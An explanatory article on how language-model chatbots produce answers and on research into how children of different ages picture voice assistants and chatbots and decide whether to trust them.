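# Explaining How Language Models Behave to Children of Different Ages

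## What has to be explained, and when a simplification is accurate

Explaining artificial intelligence to children means telling them, in words they can follow, what a machine does when it answers a question and how far to believe the answer. The machine is usually a chatbot, such as ChatGPT, that people converse with in writing or speech. The chatbot's answers come from a language model, a program trained on a great deal of text that produces writing piece by piece. Parents and teachers have to simplify how this works because the full explanation involves mathematics that most adults have never encountered. Psychologists who study how children decide whom to believe, and researchers in computing education, have begun to study how children understand these simplifications. The practical question is which simplifications help a child accept a chatbot's right answers and doubt its wrong ones.

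### From a question to an answer

Suppose a nine-year-old types "How many moons does Mars have?" and the chatbot replies that Mars has two moons, Phobos and Deimos.

Software first cuts the question into tokens. Google's *Introduction to Large Language Models* explains that a token can be a word, part of a word or a single character. "Moons" is probably one token, while a rare name like Phobos may need two or three. Each token has a number, and the language model works on the numbers. It uses the whole conversation so far to calculate how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The vocabulary often has more than a hundred thousand tokens. Once the reply has reached "Mars has", the token "two" might have a probability of 97%, with the remaining 3% divided among "only", "exactly" and thousands of others (the figures are invented). The software picks one token, adds it to the end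 of the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The next token is "moons", followed perhaps by a comma or "called". The loop stops when the software picks a special token that marks the end of the answer.

Often the probabilities are much more evenly spread than that. Google's course uses the sentence "When I hear rain on my roof, I _______ in my kitchen", and in the Japanese edition, *大規模言語モデルの概要*, "make soup" is the likeliest entry at 9.4%, followed by warming a kettle at 5.2% and cowering at 3.6%. A program can take the likeliest entry or draw at random from those above some threshold. The random draw is one reason why asking the same question twice can produce differently worded answers. The kitchen sentence has text on both sides of the gap, but chatbots generally work only from the text before it. Loyola Marymount University's *Introduction to Large Language Models* describes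 the biggest category of language models this way. Any of these entries would be acceptable in the kitchen sentence, but a program uses the same procedure to fill in the number of moons Mars has, where only one answer is true.

### How "two" came out on top

Nothing in that loop opens an encyclopedia. The high score for "two" is left over from training, which has two main stages.

In the first stage, called pre-training, a training program runs the model on real text and compares its probabilities for the next token with the token that actually came next. The program then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers very slightly to make the real token more probable. Sentences about the two moons of Mars recur in writing on astronomy, so after enough adjustments the model gives "two" a high probability before "moons" in such sentences. The trained model consists of these adjusted numbers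 rather than stored pages, although models can reproduce some much-repeated passages word for word.

The amount of training text is hard to picture. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company trained the model, released in September 2026, on more than 10 trillion tokens: public web pages, reference works, computer code, material from partners, text people wrote for training, and synthetic text from other models. Assuming three quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute without ever sleeping would need more than 50,000 years to read it all.

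After pre-training alone, a model can continue text well but is poor at answering questions. It might follow the child's question with four more quiz questions about planets, because quiz questions often come in lists. The second stage, post-training, changes this. People write examples of good answers, people or programs score the model's attempts, and the training program adjusts the model's numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. For its Gemini models, Google (2026) lists three kinds of material at this stage: examples of instructions, data on which answers people preferred, and data for reinforcement learning, which is the method based on scoring attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that trains the model to produce a long internal "chain of thought" before it responds, so the model may generate hundreds of tokens that the child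 never sees. OpenAI also included its rules for under-18s in post-training. One of them is that the model should not take part in romantic role-play when it has reason to think the user is a minor. An adult who explains only pre-training can't explain that refusal, because the web contains plenty of romance.

Tools are the last part to explain, and they are optional. When a chatbot has web search, the model can write a search query. Other software runs the query and adds the text of the pages it finds to the conversation, and the model continues predicting from there. The model needs a search to answer a question about last night's football result, but hardly needs one for a question about the moons of Mars.

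The leading products of late 2026 use nearly all of this. OpenAI mentions both pre-training and reinforcement learning on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, and lists browsing among the model's strengths. Google's two training stages also appear in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, which covers an earlier version. Anthropic describes a similar mix of public internet text, public and private datasets and synthetic data for Claude Fable 5. The voice assistants that researchers studied before about 2023, such as Alexa and Siri, mostly did not run on language models, so findings about them apply only partly to these products.

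### Judging a short version by what it leads a child to expect

A nine-year-old doesn't need all of that, so a short explanation can leave most of it out. A better test than completeness is whether a child who believed the explanation would correctly predict how the chatbot behaves.

The explanation "it builds its answer one little piece at a time" leaves out tokens, probabilities, both stages of training and the search tool, but it implies nothing false. A child who believes it will expect the answer to appear bit by bit and perhaps to differ on another day, and both things happen. "It looks up the answer" is shorter and sounds more helpful, but a child who believes it will expect every answer to come from a page somewhere, and will expect the chatbot to give no answer when no such page exists. That is false without search, because the chatbot may still give a fluent answer. With search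 on, the explanation becomes partly true, which makes it hard to settle on one wording.

"It learns from what you tell it" is harder to judge. OpenAI may use ChatGPT conversations to train later models, depending on the user's settings, so the sentence is true in one sense. But a child will probably take it to mean that if she corrects a mistake today, her friend will get the right answer tomorrow. The correction will normally not reach the friend, because ordinary chatting does not change the model's numbers. A literally true sentence can still fail the test, because the test applies to what the child expects, not what the adult means. Applying it fully therefore requires asking children what they expect.

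An explanation also has to help the child predict how the model will behave, above all when its answers are likely to be right. "It's a very big computer doing lots of sums" leads to no false predictions, mainly because it leads to hardly any predictions. The same requirement applies to the classroom game in which pupils guess the next word of a sentence.

Two older ideas about teaching take opposite positions on whether a simplification has to be true. In *The Process of Education* (1960), the American psychologist Jerome Bruner proposed that a teacher can teach any subject to a child at any stage of development in some intellectually honest form. Bruner wanted classes to return to the same idea over the years and go deeper each time, so the first version had to be something that later versions could build on. The biologist Jack Cohen and the mathematician Ian Stewart used the phrase "lies-to-children"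 for false statements that prepare a child for truer ones. The phrase became widely known through *The Science of Discworld* (1999), which they wrote with the novelist Terry Pratchett. A common example is the description of the atom as a tiny solar system.

Such a lie is defensible if it is corrected later and the child does little with it in the meantime. The solar-system model of the atom meets both conditions tolerably well, because chemistry lessons replace it and twelve-year-olds don't base decisions on it. A false picture of a chatbot is much harder to defend, because the child may act on it the same afternoon, over homework or a worry about her health, and no one can be sure it will be corrected. *Me, myself and AI* (2025), a report by the British online-safety organisation Internet Matters, reports that 57% of children surveyed said they had spoken with teachers or their school about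 AI, and only 18% of those recalled more than one conversation. Bruner's standard is therefore the safer default here, though we need evidence to know whether there is an honest explanation that a four-year-old can understand.

### Two rates, not one amount of trust

The expectations that matter most concern reliability, and two rates describe how well a child handles it. Under-reliance is the share of a chatbot's correct answers that the child rejects, and over-reliance is the share of its wrong answers that she accepts. Calibrated trust is high where the source is usually right and low where it is often wrong, so a child who has it shows low rates of both.

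A hypothetical example shows why one number is not enough. Three pupils each receive the same 100 answers, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. Ana accepts everything, so she accepts 100% of the right answers and 100% of the wrong ones. Ben has heard that chatbots make things up, so he rejects every second answer, regardless of topic. He accepts 50% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. This avoids five errors but loses 45 correct answers, and nine in ten of the answers he accepts are right, the same as for Ana. Chloe has learned which kinds of question tend to go wrong and checks those answers. She accepts 81 of the right answers (90%) and 2 of the wrong ones (20%). Ben is more suspicious than Ana, but only Chloe is better than Ana at telling right answers from wrong ones.

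Surveys of trust seldom separate the two rates. Internet Matters found that 40% of children who had used a chatbot had no concerns about following its advice, and another 36% were unsure whether they should be concerned. *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, found that 40% of AI users aged 13 to 17 would trust a news article written by AI at least as much as one written by a human, while 43% would trust it less. These figures are a reason for concern, but they don't measure over-reliance, because nobody checked whether the advice was good, and a child who follows good advice without concern has made no mistake.

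### How many children already use chatbots

Adults often explain chatbots to children who already use them. The table gives recent figures by age, though its three rows measure slightly different things.

| Source | Place and time | What counts as use | Share of children, by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert and colleagues | Australia, February–March 2026 | Child reports ever having used an AI assistant | 64% at 10–12; 86% at 13–15; 89% at 16–17 |
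| Internet Matters | UK, April–May 2025 | Child reports having used an AI chatbot | 53% at 9–11; 67% at 15–17 |
| Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues | US, September 2024–April 2025 | Monitoring software records a chatbot app in use on the child's own device | 5.6% at 4–7; 9.4% at 8–9; 20.5% at 10–12; 42.0% at 13–14; 50.4% at 15–17 |

The newest figures come from *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's eSafety Commissioner based on a survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17. Researchers recruited the children through parents on a commercial online panel. They used quotas and weights to match the sample to the population on age, gender, region and several other traits, but people who join survey panels may still differ from people who don't. The survey didn't cover Alexa or Siri. Among children who had used an assistant or an AI companion (a chatbot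 sold as a friend or partner), 83% had asked for information or an explanation, so the question about Mars is typical. A third had asked for advice about their physical health.

Internet Matters describes its sample of 1,000 British children aged 9 to 17 as representative. Its fieldwork took place ten months before the Australian fieldwork. That is a long gap in this field, given that the share of children in Internet Matters' surveys who used ChatGPT had nearly doubled in the 18 months before its fieldwork, from 23% to 43%.

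The American row looks low, mostly because of how the data were collected. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) used records from 6,488 children whose parents had installed Aura, a commercial monitoring app. These records leave out what a child did on a school computer or a friend's phone, and families who pay for monitoring may also be stricter than most. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) instead asked 1,458 American teenagers directly in autumn 2025, reaching them through parents on a standing national survey panel. In that survey, 64% of those aged 13 to 17 said they used chatbots. However, "ever used" can include very light use. Half of the users in the Aura records averaged eleven seconds a day or less.

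There is little evidence about children under ten. The Aura records cover 215 children aged 4 to 7, of whom 12 had used a chatbot app. A companion paper, *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, July 2026), examined what 3,363 young people aged 1 to 17 typed into chatbot apps. It gives no rates of use because it included only chatbot users, all from families that had switched on the Aura app's optional keyboard. Only 98 were under ten, and eight of those were listed as one-year-olds. The authors suppose that some parents mistyped a birth date or that someone else in the family was using the device.

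The study is valuable because it shows what children typed. A language model, checked against human coders, sorted 42,355 daily records, each covering one child's typing into one app on one day. At ages 16 and 17, about 80% of the records included use of the chatbot as a tool for homework, facts or writing. Among users under 12, about half did, while 15% to 24% contained violence, usually as part of a made-up story, and 11% to 19% contained sexual role-play. These percentages come from 429 children, some of whom may be monitored because their parents were worried about them, so they should not be taken to represent all young users. They still suggest that an explanation covering only homework and wrong facts would miss much of what some younger children do with a chatbot.

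## How children of different ages picture voice assistants and chatbots

Children form a picture of voice assistants and chatbots before anyone explains them. A six-year-old who hears Alexa tell jokes at breakfast already has expectations about whether it can hear her, whether it minds being shouted at and how it knows the weather. Psychologists call this picture a mental model, which people use to predict what a thing will do, whether or not the model is right. What an adult tells a child about chatbots has to either fit the child's existing model or replace it.

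### Few children think it is alive

In *The Child's Conception of the World* (1929), the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget gave the best-known account of how young children see objects. He asked children which things are alive and which can know or feel, and he used the word animism for their tendency to credit objects with life and awareness. The youngest children said that almost anything active or useful was alive. Older children limited life to things that move, then to things that move by themselves, and only at about 11 or 12 to animals and plants. If Piaget was right, a voice assistant should seem very much alive to a five-year-old.

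Later research suggested that preschoolers were less confused than they had seemed. In 1988 the psychologists Christine Massey and Rochel Gelman showed three- and four-year-olds photographs of unfamiliar animals, statues and wheeled objects, and most of the children could tell which ones could go up a hill by themselves.

School-age children rarely mistake a voice assistant for a living thing. Andries and Robertson (2023), in *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings*, surveyed 166 children aged 8 to 11 at two Scottish primary schools in autumn 2022 and interviewed 28 aged about 6 to 12 in small groups. When the survey asked what technology like Alexa is, 82% chose "artificial intelligence", 15% "object", 1% "human" and 1% "animal". In the interviews, children said that a switched-off speaker was charging, updating or asleep, and none suggested that switching it off would hurt it. Earlier studies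 summarised in the paper also found that children say the device isn't alive and can't breathe, yet credit it with intelligence and the ability to make friends. Some researchers think children are forming a new category between person and object.

It is less clear how children picture chatbots before school age. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of children and chatbots that run on large language models (LLMs). One study gave Australian children aged 3 to 5 a talking tree. When a chatbot was silent, children in that study and in another with 8- to 12-year-olds variously said that it was hungry, tired, scared or dead. These words alone don't prove that the children thought the chatbot was alive, since adults also say that a phone is dead.

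### Clever, and perhaps with feelings

Children are much surer that the machine is clever than that it feels anything. The table shows the Scottish survey answers about smart speakers, which are devices with built-in voice assistants.

| Question about the smart speaker | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it smart? | 79% | 12% | 9% |
| Does it always give correct information? | 35% | 44% | 21% |
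| Can it make decisions? | 33% | 40% | 27% |
| Can it think for itself? | 29% | 39% | 32% |
| Does it have feelings? | 28% | 37% | 35% |
| Can it feel offended? | 23% | 50% | 27% |
| Does it choose to do things? | 13% | 32% | 55% |

The interviewed children generally ranked the speaker above themselves and below scientists. They judged it by its speed and the number of facts it could produce, although speed is very weak evidence that an answer is right. One boy said Alexa had told him in about a second how many people play the video game Fortnite, which he thought would take scientists ten minutes.

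In the interviews, younger children were more likely to see emotion in Alexa, saying for example that it sang "Happy Birthday" because it was happy or went quiet because it was sulking. In the survey, the 8-year-olds and 11-year-olds most often answered that it has no feelings (40%), while the most common answer among the 9- and 10-year-olds was "maybe" (49% and 44%). Uncertainty did not decline steadily with age, but with between 33 and 55 children in each year group, the higher uncertainty among the 9- and 10-year-olds may be due to chance. The 11-year-olds were more likely than younger children to call Alexa smart, even though they realised that its information was sometimes wrong.

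In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025) had 23 American children aged 5 and 6 make up stories with Fluffo, a cartoon red panda whose lines came from the language model GPT-4. The researchers measured anthropomorphism, which means attributing human characteristics to something that is not human, with five yes-or-no questions in each of several areas. On average, the children answered yes to 4.4 out of 5 questions about knowing and learning, 4.0 about seeing and hearing, 3.7 about imagining and 3.6 about feeling. When asked about their own parents, they averaged between 4.6 and 5.0, so they were not just saying yes to everything. Age made no difference within this group, but the oldest child was only 20 months older than the youngest.

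The scores may be high because the researchers introduced Fluffo as a character from the nearby mountains, and it had a moving face and greeted each child by name. The children may have been answering within the fiction, as adults do when they say that Winnie-the-Pooh likes honey. Brain recordings from 18 of the children hint that they were not just pretending to be polite. Those who credited Fluffo with more seeing and hearing showed more activity, when alone with it, in a frontal area involved in thinking about other minds. However, the relation reversed when a parent joined in, and that session always came last, so the result is hard to interpret.

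By their teens, most young people no longer think AI has feelings, but many still think it can act on purpose. Pan, Xu and Ward (2025), in *Exploring Associations Among AI Usage, Anthropomorphism, and Perceived Human Uniqueness in Adolescents*, asked 487 adolescents aged 13 to 19 to rate AI and humans from 0 to 10. AI averaged 2.7 for the capacity to feel, compared with 8.7 for humans, and at least half of the respondents gave AI a 0 or a 1. AI averaged 4.6 for the capacity to plan and do things on purpose, with answers spread widely across the scale. The 19-year-olds rated AI no differently from the 13-year-olds.

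### Where the answers come from

In Scotland, some children thought a person at a computer listened to each question and typed the reply. One girl in a group of eight-year-olds thought that "someone spoke into a speaker and said every possible thing in the world". When another girl wondered whether programmers had entered an answer to every question, a friend objected that the programmers would have needed to know the future to answer questions about the weather. The same friend was puzzled that Alexa, at six years old, could know so much. A boy in the last year of primary school, aged 11 or 12, thought the designers were smart, not Alexa.

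Some of these guesses were sensible for the machines of the time. Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) note in *If My Toy Could Talk* that Hello Barbie, an earlier talking doll, chose its replies from more than 8,000 prerecorded lines. A child who believed the voice was recorded would have predicted that doll's behavior rather well.

*Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of how children think AI works internally. Reasoning is hard to discuss with an eight-year-old, so the researchers began with puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a test that AI companies also use. Each puzzle shows two grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Outside knowledge doesn't help, so a child who thinks AI could solve the puzzles has to explain how it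 would do so without relying on stored facts.

The first phase was a design session with eight children aged 7 to 14, in grades 3 to 8 of American schools. They solved puzzles and then invented ones that would be easy for them but hard for AI. An eight-year-old boy offered a riddle about how to get out of a box with only a baseball bat (three strikes and you're out). A seven-year-old asked for a circle made of square pixels, and a nine-year-old girl asked how to start a relationship. A fourteen-year-old wanted AI to pick the odd one out from a zombie, a witch, a unicorn and a ghost, which she thought needed human experience. The children expected AI to fail at jokes, feelings, unfamiliar formats and everyday concepts. Dangol and colleagues point out that several of these supposed limits were already out of date. Two children insisted that AI cannot use Google, though chatbots with search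 could by then retrieve web pages. A child who underestimates AI in this way may turn down good help.

In the second phase, 106 children in grades 3 to 8 (roughly ages 8 to 14) tried the puzzles at a university open day. Each child then wrote down whether they thought AI could solve the puzzles, and how. Two researchers sorted the answers into three models.

Thirty-four children held the "inherent" model, the belief that AI can reason simply because it is AI. A girl in grade 4 (aged 9 or 10) wrote, "Because they are robots." Others in this group cited AI's speed or said they had seen it do tenth-grade calculus.

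Another 34 children held the deductive model, in which AI applies rules or knowledge that came from somewhere else. Another girl in grade 4 wrote, "If the people who program it can, AI can do it too." Some children in this group instead attributed AI's abilities to the user's instructions or to access to the entire web.

The remaining 38 held the inductive model, in which AI learns patterns from examples. A sixth-grade girl, aged 11 or 12, wrote that AI systems "need to be trained and have a really big data set".

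The inherent model became rarer with each grade, and no child in grades 7 or 8 (ages 12 to 14) held it. The inductive model became more common and was the leading view by grade 7. The deductive model showed no steady trend. The association between grade and model was moderate (Cramér's V of 0.39, on a scale from 0 to 1) and statistically significant.

The direction of this trend is believable, but the details are less certain. The sample had two children in grade 3, 13 in grade 7 and eight in grade 8, so the finding that the inherent model disappears in the two oldest grades is based on 21 children. Because three of the six grades had so few children, half the cells in the researchers' table had an expected count below five, a level at which their chi-square test becomes unreliable. The researchers also based their sorting on short written answers. A boy in grade 6 wrote that AI is "quicker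 to find the patterns than humans", which they coded as inherent because of the word "quicker", although another reader might have focused on "patterns". Older children may also have picked up the phrase "trained on data" without being able to use it to predict anything, and families who choose to spend a day at a university science event probably hear that phrase more than most.

Children's expectations about AI's reliability depend on their mental model of it. A child who thinks AI is clever by nature has no reason to expect it to do worse on one question than on another. A child who thinks programmers put the knowledge in should expect mistakes only where they left something out. A child who thinks AI gets its answers from the web, which the study also counts as a deductive model, expects every answer to come from a web page. The inductive model comes closest to how pre-training works,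 and a child who holds it could work out that AI does better where it has had plenty of examples. It still leaves out reward-based training, which Dangol and colleagues say neither talk of data nor talk of programming captures.

### Who controls it, and who is listening

Most of the Scottish children did not think a smart speaker chooses what it does. In the interviews they generally said that it follows people's instructions, and one child suggested that the company that makes it might be in control. This was a reasonable view of control, but they understood less about where their data goes. In the survey, 71% said they would be upset if strangers could hear what they told the speaker. Interviewees imagined burglars and hackers, or secrets travelling from one Alexa to the next until the whole world knew. None of them showed awareness that outside companies might already receive some of their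 family's data through Alexa's add-on programs, called skills.

These findings are now partly out of date. The Alexa of 2022 mostly matched spoken requests to commands and databases, and it failed so often that a group of 11- and 12-year-olds could imitate its apology for not knowing something. An assistant that runs on a language model can reply fluently to almost anything, refer back to what the child said earlier and stay in character for a whole conversation, so the theory that it is a recorded voice no longer predicts what it does. Children have also lost a useful clue to the machine's limits, which was how often it said it didn't know. If the Scottish survey were repeated with these assistants, children would probably attribute more thinking and feeling to them.

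### Toys that hold a conversation

Some soft toys now contain a microphone, a speaker and a connection to a language model. In October 2025, members of the same research group tried three of these toys, made by the company Curio, with eight children aged 6 to 11. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the children tried to place each toy in a familiar social role, such as a peer, an authority or a companion. The toys often misunderstood them, or seemed too clever for a toy one moment and not clever enough the next. When this happened, the children kept playing, but they tested and provoked the toys and their play became increasingly hostile.

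Xiao and colleagues had 76 children aged 7 to 9 (grades 2 and 3) design talking toys in a two-week workshop at five American elementary schools. The children photographed a toy of their own, described its job, personality and rules, and then talked to the character that a language model produced. Most designed a kind, helpful toy. They mainly asked it about its identity and what it knew, but also tested its memory and abilities. When the toy did not behave as they had designed it, they usually corrected it in conversation and tested it again. Few went back to change the settings they had written. This looks like the way people correct each other, though the children may just have found it easier to keep talking than to reopen a menu.

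Neither study included children under six, although many children that young are likely to meet a language model in a toy. Xiao and colleagues mention one study with younger children, which found problems with taking turns, the toy's emotional responses and fitting the toy into pretend play. Only about a fifth of the studies in Jayathilake and Ma's review included children they class as preschool thinkers.

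### Knowing it is a machine and chatting anyway

Jayathilake and Ma use the term "dual consciousness" when a child knows that a chatbot is a machine but still treats it socially, which they found in eight of their 35 studies. A child might say that humans programmed the chatbot and then ask it what its favourite colour is. Jayathilake and Ma compare this to the suspension of disbelief, in which a person goes along with an illusion without being fooled by it. Children do something similar when they feed a doll.

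The idea helps to explain why children's survey answers often seem not to match their behaviour. A child who ticks "artificial intelligence" and then says goodnight to the speaker has not necessarily contradicted herself. But a social question is weak evidence about any particular child, because she may be asking it as a test. The seven- to nine-year-olds who asked their toys who they were, for example, may have been checking whether the design had worked. The pattern turned up in eight of 35 studies, but that count doesn't measure the share of children who think this way. If the pattern is common, telling a child that a device is only a machine mostly repeats what she already knows, which is relevant to experiments in which children are told that a machine has no mind.

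Jayathilake and Ma also sort their findings by Piaget's stages of thought. In the preoperational stage (about 2 to 7), children reason with symbols but not yet systematically. In the concrete operational stage (7 to 11), they reason logically about tangible things, and in the formal operational stage (12 and over), they can reason in the abstract. Jayathilake and Ma conclude that how children anthropomorphize depends on their stage, and that dual consciousness, which they regard as protective, is largely missing in the youngest group.

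The review doesn't support these bands, because it assigned them from the age range of each study, not from any measure of how the children reasoned. It put a study of children aged 2 to 8 in the preoperational band and one of people aged 10 to 19 in the formal band. Two of its most striking results, that only adolescents deliberately abuse chatbots and that only they treat them as romantic partners, come from a single study of 13- to 17-year-olds, which included no younger children for comparison. The review's table also lists two forms of dual consciousness in the preoperational band. The review acknowledges that the boundaries are "analytic approximations", and plain ages would have been just as informative. Researchers could test the bands by giving children of the same age separate reasoning tasks and checking whether the results predict how they picture a chatbot.

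In a 2025 proposal summarised by Jayathilake and Ma, San Hong, Yejin Kang and Woojin Park adapt Piaget's stages to describe how a person's understanding of AI develops. A user first treats the chatbot as a social partner, then grasps what it is useful for without knowing how it works, and finally reasons about the computation behind it. Users progress when the chatbot surprises them. A hallucination, meaning a fluent statement that is false or has no basis in its sources, conflicts with the user's picture of the chatbot and forces them to revise it. The proposal is theoretical, but it predicts that people who have seen more of a chatbot's mistakes should think of it less as a person.

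### Age, experience or culture

The results from teenagers don't fit that prediction well. Pan and colleagues found that heavier users of AI credited it with more of a mind. With age held constant, teenagers one point higher on a five-point scale of use rated AI about 0.7 points higher on purpose and 0.9 points higher on feeling, both on ten-point scales. The measure of use was broad enough to include unlocking a phone with a face or fingerprint. The survey also questioned teenagers only once, so those who already see a mind in AI may use it more. Still, familiarity doesn't guarantee that teenagers will see AI as more mechanical.

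The puzzle study found no reliable link between the children's models and which kinds of AI they had used, or how many. The researchers had expected chatbot users to differ because some chatbots display their reasoning step by step. The result for chatbots fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.076), and a study this size could easily miss a modest effect.

*Designing Smarter Conversational Agents for Kids* (2025) argues that children's mental models also depend on what they are trying to do and what has worked before. Counting hours or products may therefore be the wrong way to measure experience. Two girls could spend equal time with a chatbot and picture it differently because one uses it to check spellings and the other uses it for company.

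Differences between age groups are hard to interpret because older children have also had more computing lessons. Some of the older Scottish children reasoned about Alexa by recalling a lesson in which they wrote exact instructions for making a jam sandwich. That lesson fits ordinary programs, but it encourages the view that somebody wrote out every step a chatbot takes. The shift towards talking about patterns and data in the puzzle study could reflect maturing thought, better lessons or both, and the study's design can't separate them.

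Of the three, culture has the least evidence. Dangol and colleagues cite an earlier study in which children were less sceptical of AI's abilities where assistants were more a part of daily life, but exposure rather than culture could explain this. The Scottish schools were in mostly comfortable areas, all the children who met Fluffo were white, and the puzzle study drew its participants from one American region. Of the 35 studies in the review, 18 came from the United States, five from China and four from South Korea, and the search was limited to papers in English. To separate culture from exposure, researchers would need to ask children of the same age and experience in several countries the same questions about the same product.

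Age therefore roughly indicates how a group of children will picture AI, but it is a poor guide to how any one child will. In the puzzle study, one fifth grader (aged 10 or 11) wrote that AI is just really smart, another that it connects to similar puzzles online, and a third that it "observes and trains patterns". An adult can find out how a particular ten-year-old pictures the chatbot by asking her, for example, how she thinks it knew about the moons of Mars.

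## How children decide whether to believe a machine

A ten-year-old who can explain how a chatbot knew about the moons of Mars still has to decide whether to believe its next answer. She usually can't judge the answer herself, because she asked about something she didn't know. Psychologists call children's approach to this problem selective trust, which means believing one source more than another because of evidence about their accuracy, knowledge or nature. They have studied it with human speakers since the early 2000s and, more recently, with robots and voice assistants.

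### Two speakers and a new word

*Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes the classic experiment, in which a child first watches two people name familiar objects. One person is always right, while the other is always wrong and might call a ball a shoe. The child then sees an object she doesn't recognise, and the two people give it different made-up names, such as "modi" and "toma". The experimenter asks her what she thinks it is called. Since she has never heard either word, her choice shows whom she believes. In some versions, the experimenter also asks which person she would like to ask, before anyone names the new object. If children ignored how accurate each person had been, they would pick the accurate one about half the time, so researchers test whether they do so more often than that.

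From the age of 4, children fairly reliably prefer to believe a speaker who has been accurate. Results for 3-year-olds are mixed. Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues (2020), in *Shall I Trust You?*, cite one study in which 4-year-olds preferred the accurate speaker and 3-year-olds did not, and others in which 3-year-olds believed a speaker who was always right but were unforgiving of mistakes. Four-year-olds can keep learning from someone who is only sometimes wrong.

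Children can stop believing what someone says and still think that person is nearly as smart as before. Ronfard and Lane (2019), in *Children's and adults' trust in and impressions of inaccurate informants*, had 66 children aged 4 to 7 look for a hidden sticker six times, each time after hearing a wrong tip. The children quickly stopped following the tips, but their ratings of how smart the informant was fell only slightly. Similarly, the 11-year-olds in the Scottish survey called Alexa smart while knowing it was sometimes wrong. Asking a child how clever a chatbot is therefore gives an adult little idea of whether she will accept its next answer.

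### Speakers who sound sure

Chatbots tend to write in an assured tone, so it matters whether children can look past a speaker's confidence. Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014), in *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, showed 96 children aged 4 and 5 videos of two women talking about animals. Half of the children had not seen how accurate either woman had been before. They heard the women make conflicting claims about unfamiliar animals such as the pygmy sloth, one speaking confidently and the other shrugging and looking puzzled. These children sided with the confident woman 59% of the time.

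The other half first heard the women discuss four familiar animals. The confident woman was wrong every time, claiming, for instance, that whales live in the ground, while the hesitant woman was right. On the new animals, these children sided with the confident woman only about 40% of the time. Children up to 5 years and 1 month split almost evenly between the two women, while those between 5 years 2 months and 6 years sided with the confident one on 32% of questions. Most of the younger children could say afterwards which woman had been right, so forgetting doesn't explain the difference.

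A chatbot is a harder case than the woman with the whales, because it is usually right and may sound equally sure when it is wrong. Brosseau-Liard and colleagues describe an earlier study that is closer to this case. Two witnesses to an accident each got one fact right and one wrong. One was confident both times, and the other was confident only about the fact she had right. When both then gave further facts confidently, adults believed the witness whose confidence had matched her accuracy, but 5- and 6-year-olds believed the one who had always been confident. Adults who had to do another mental task at the same time chose the same witness as the children. So a 5-year-old can discount a person who is confident and consistently wrong, but at 6 she may still trust someone who sounds equally sure when right and when wrong. Adults have trouble with this too, since people's trust in chatbots follows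 fluency and confidence more than accuracy, according to the review *Why we believe chatbots*.

Given the 59% figure, a chatbot that adds "I guess" to every answer would probably lead some young children to reject correct answers. Hedging helps only if it appears mostly on answers that are likely to be wrong.

### When one speaker is a machine

By age 5, children seem to care more about a speaker's track record than about whether the speaker is human. *Preschoolers and competent robot* (Huang, 2023) summarises a study in which 5-year-olds preferred to learn from a competent robot over an incompetent human, while 3-year-olds had no preference. The results were the same whether the robot looked like a person or a truck. *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, 2026), a conference abstract, reports that 3-year-olds noticed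 who was accurate but hesitated to follow an accurate robot over an inaccurate human.

This hesitation may have more to do with leniency towards people than with distrust of machines. In *Living in a digital ecology* (2025), 180 Chinese preschoolers with an average age of just over 4 each met one voice assistant, robot or human, which was either accurate or inaccurate. The children's trust in a machine depended on its accuracy, but they trusted the human even after hearing mistakes. Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more*, found a similar difference among the younger of 120 Singaporean children aged 3 to 5.

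Studies disagree on whether younger or older children are more inclined to trust a robot over a human. Stower, Kappas and Sommer showed 111 children aged 3 to 6 videos of a human and a robot. When both had been right, the children tended to trust the robot more, and this preference was stronger in the younger ones, according to PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*. Di Dio and colleagues found the opposite trend among 94 Italian children, with 3-year-olds favouring the human and 7-year-olds the robot. However, each age group had only 22 to 25 children, and overall the children trusted the human and the robot about equally.

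In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) tracked how trust changed when an accurate human or robot partner began making mistakes. In each of eight rounds, 168 children aged 4 to 7 saw an unfamiliar object with three possible names. The partner suggested one name, the child chose a name, and the game revealed the answer. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four.

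In the first round, about 61% of the children took the suggestion, although they knew nothing about the partner and would have picked that name a third of the time by chance. After four right answers and one mistake, between 57% and 68% of each group still followed the partner. After a second mistake, this fell to between 25% and 43% in five of the six groups, and to 7% among children whose human partner boasted of having told them the wrong name.

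Older children were more sceptical than younger ones, even while the robot or human was right. Children trusted the robot and the human at similar rates overall, but 6- and 7-year-olds were more willing to keep trusting a robot that apologised than a human who gave the same apology. That finding comes from an exploratory analysis and the estimate is imprecise, but it is troubling if it holds, because chatbots readily apologise when a user corrects them, and the apology is no evidence that the next answer will be right.

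### What children hear about the machine's abilities

It is less clear whether children have to believe that a machine can think before they will learn from it. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, summarised a study in which young children learned from a robot only if it was accurate and also seemed to have a mind of its own. Flanagan and colleagues found no such effect, but children in their study who thought the robot knew the answers to a lot of questions trusted it more.

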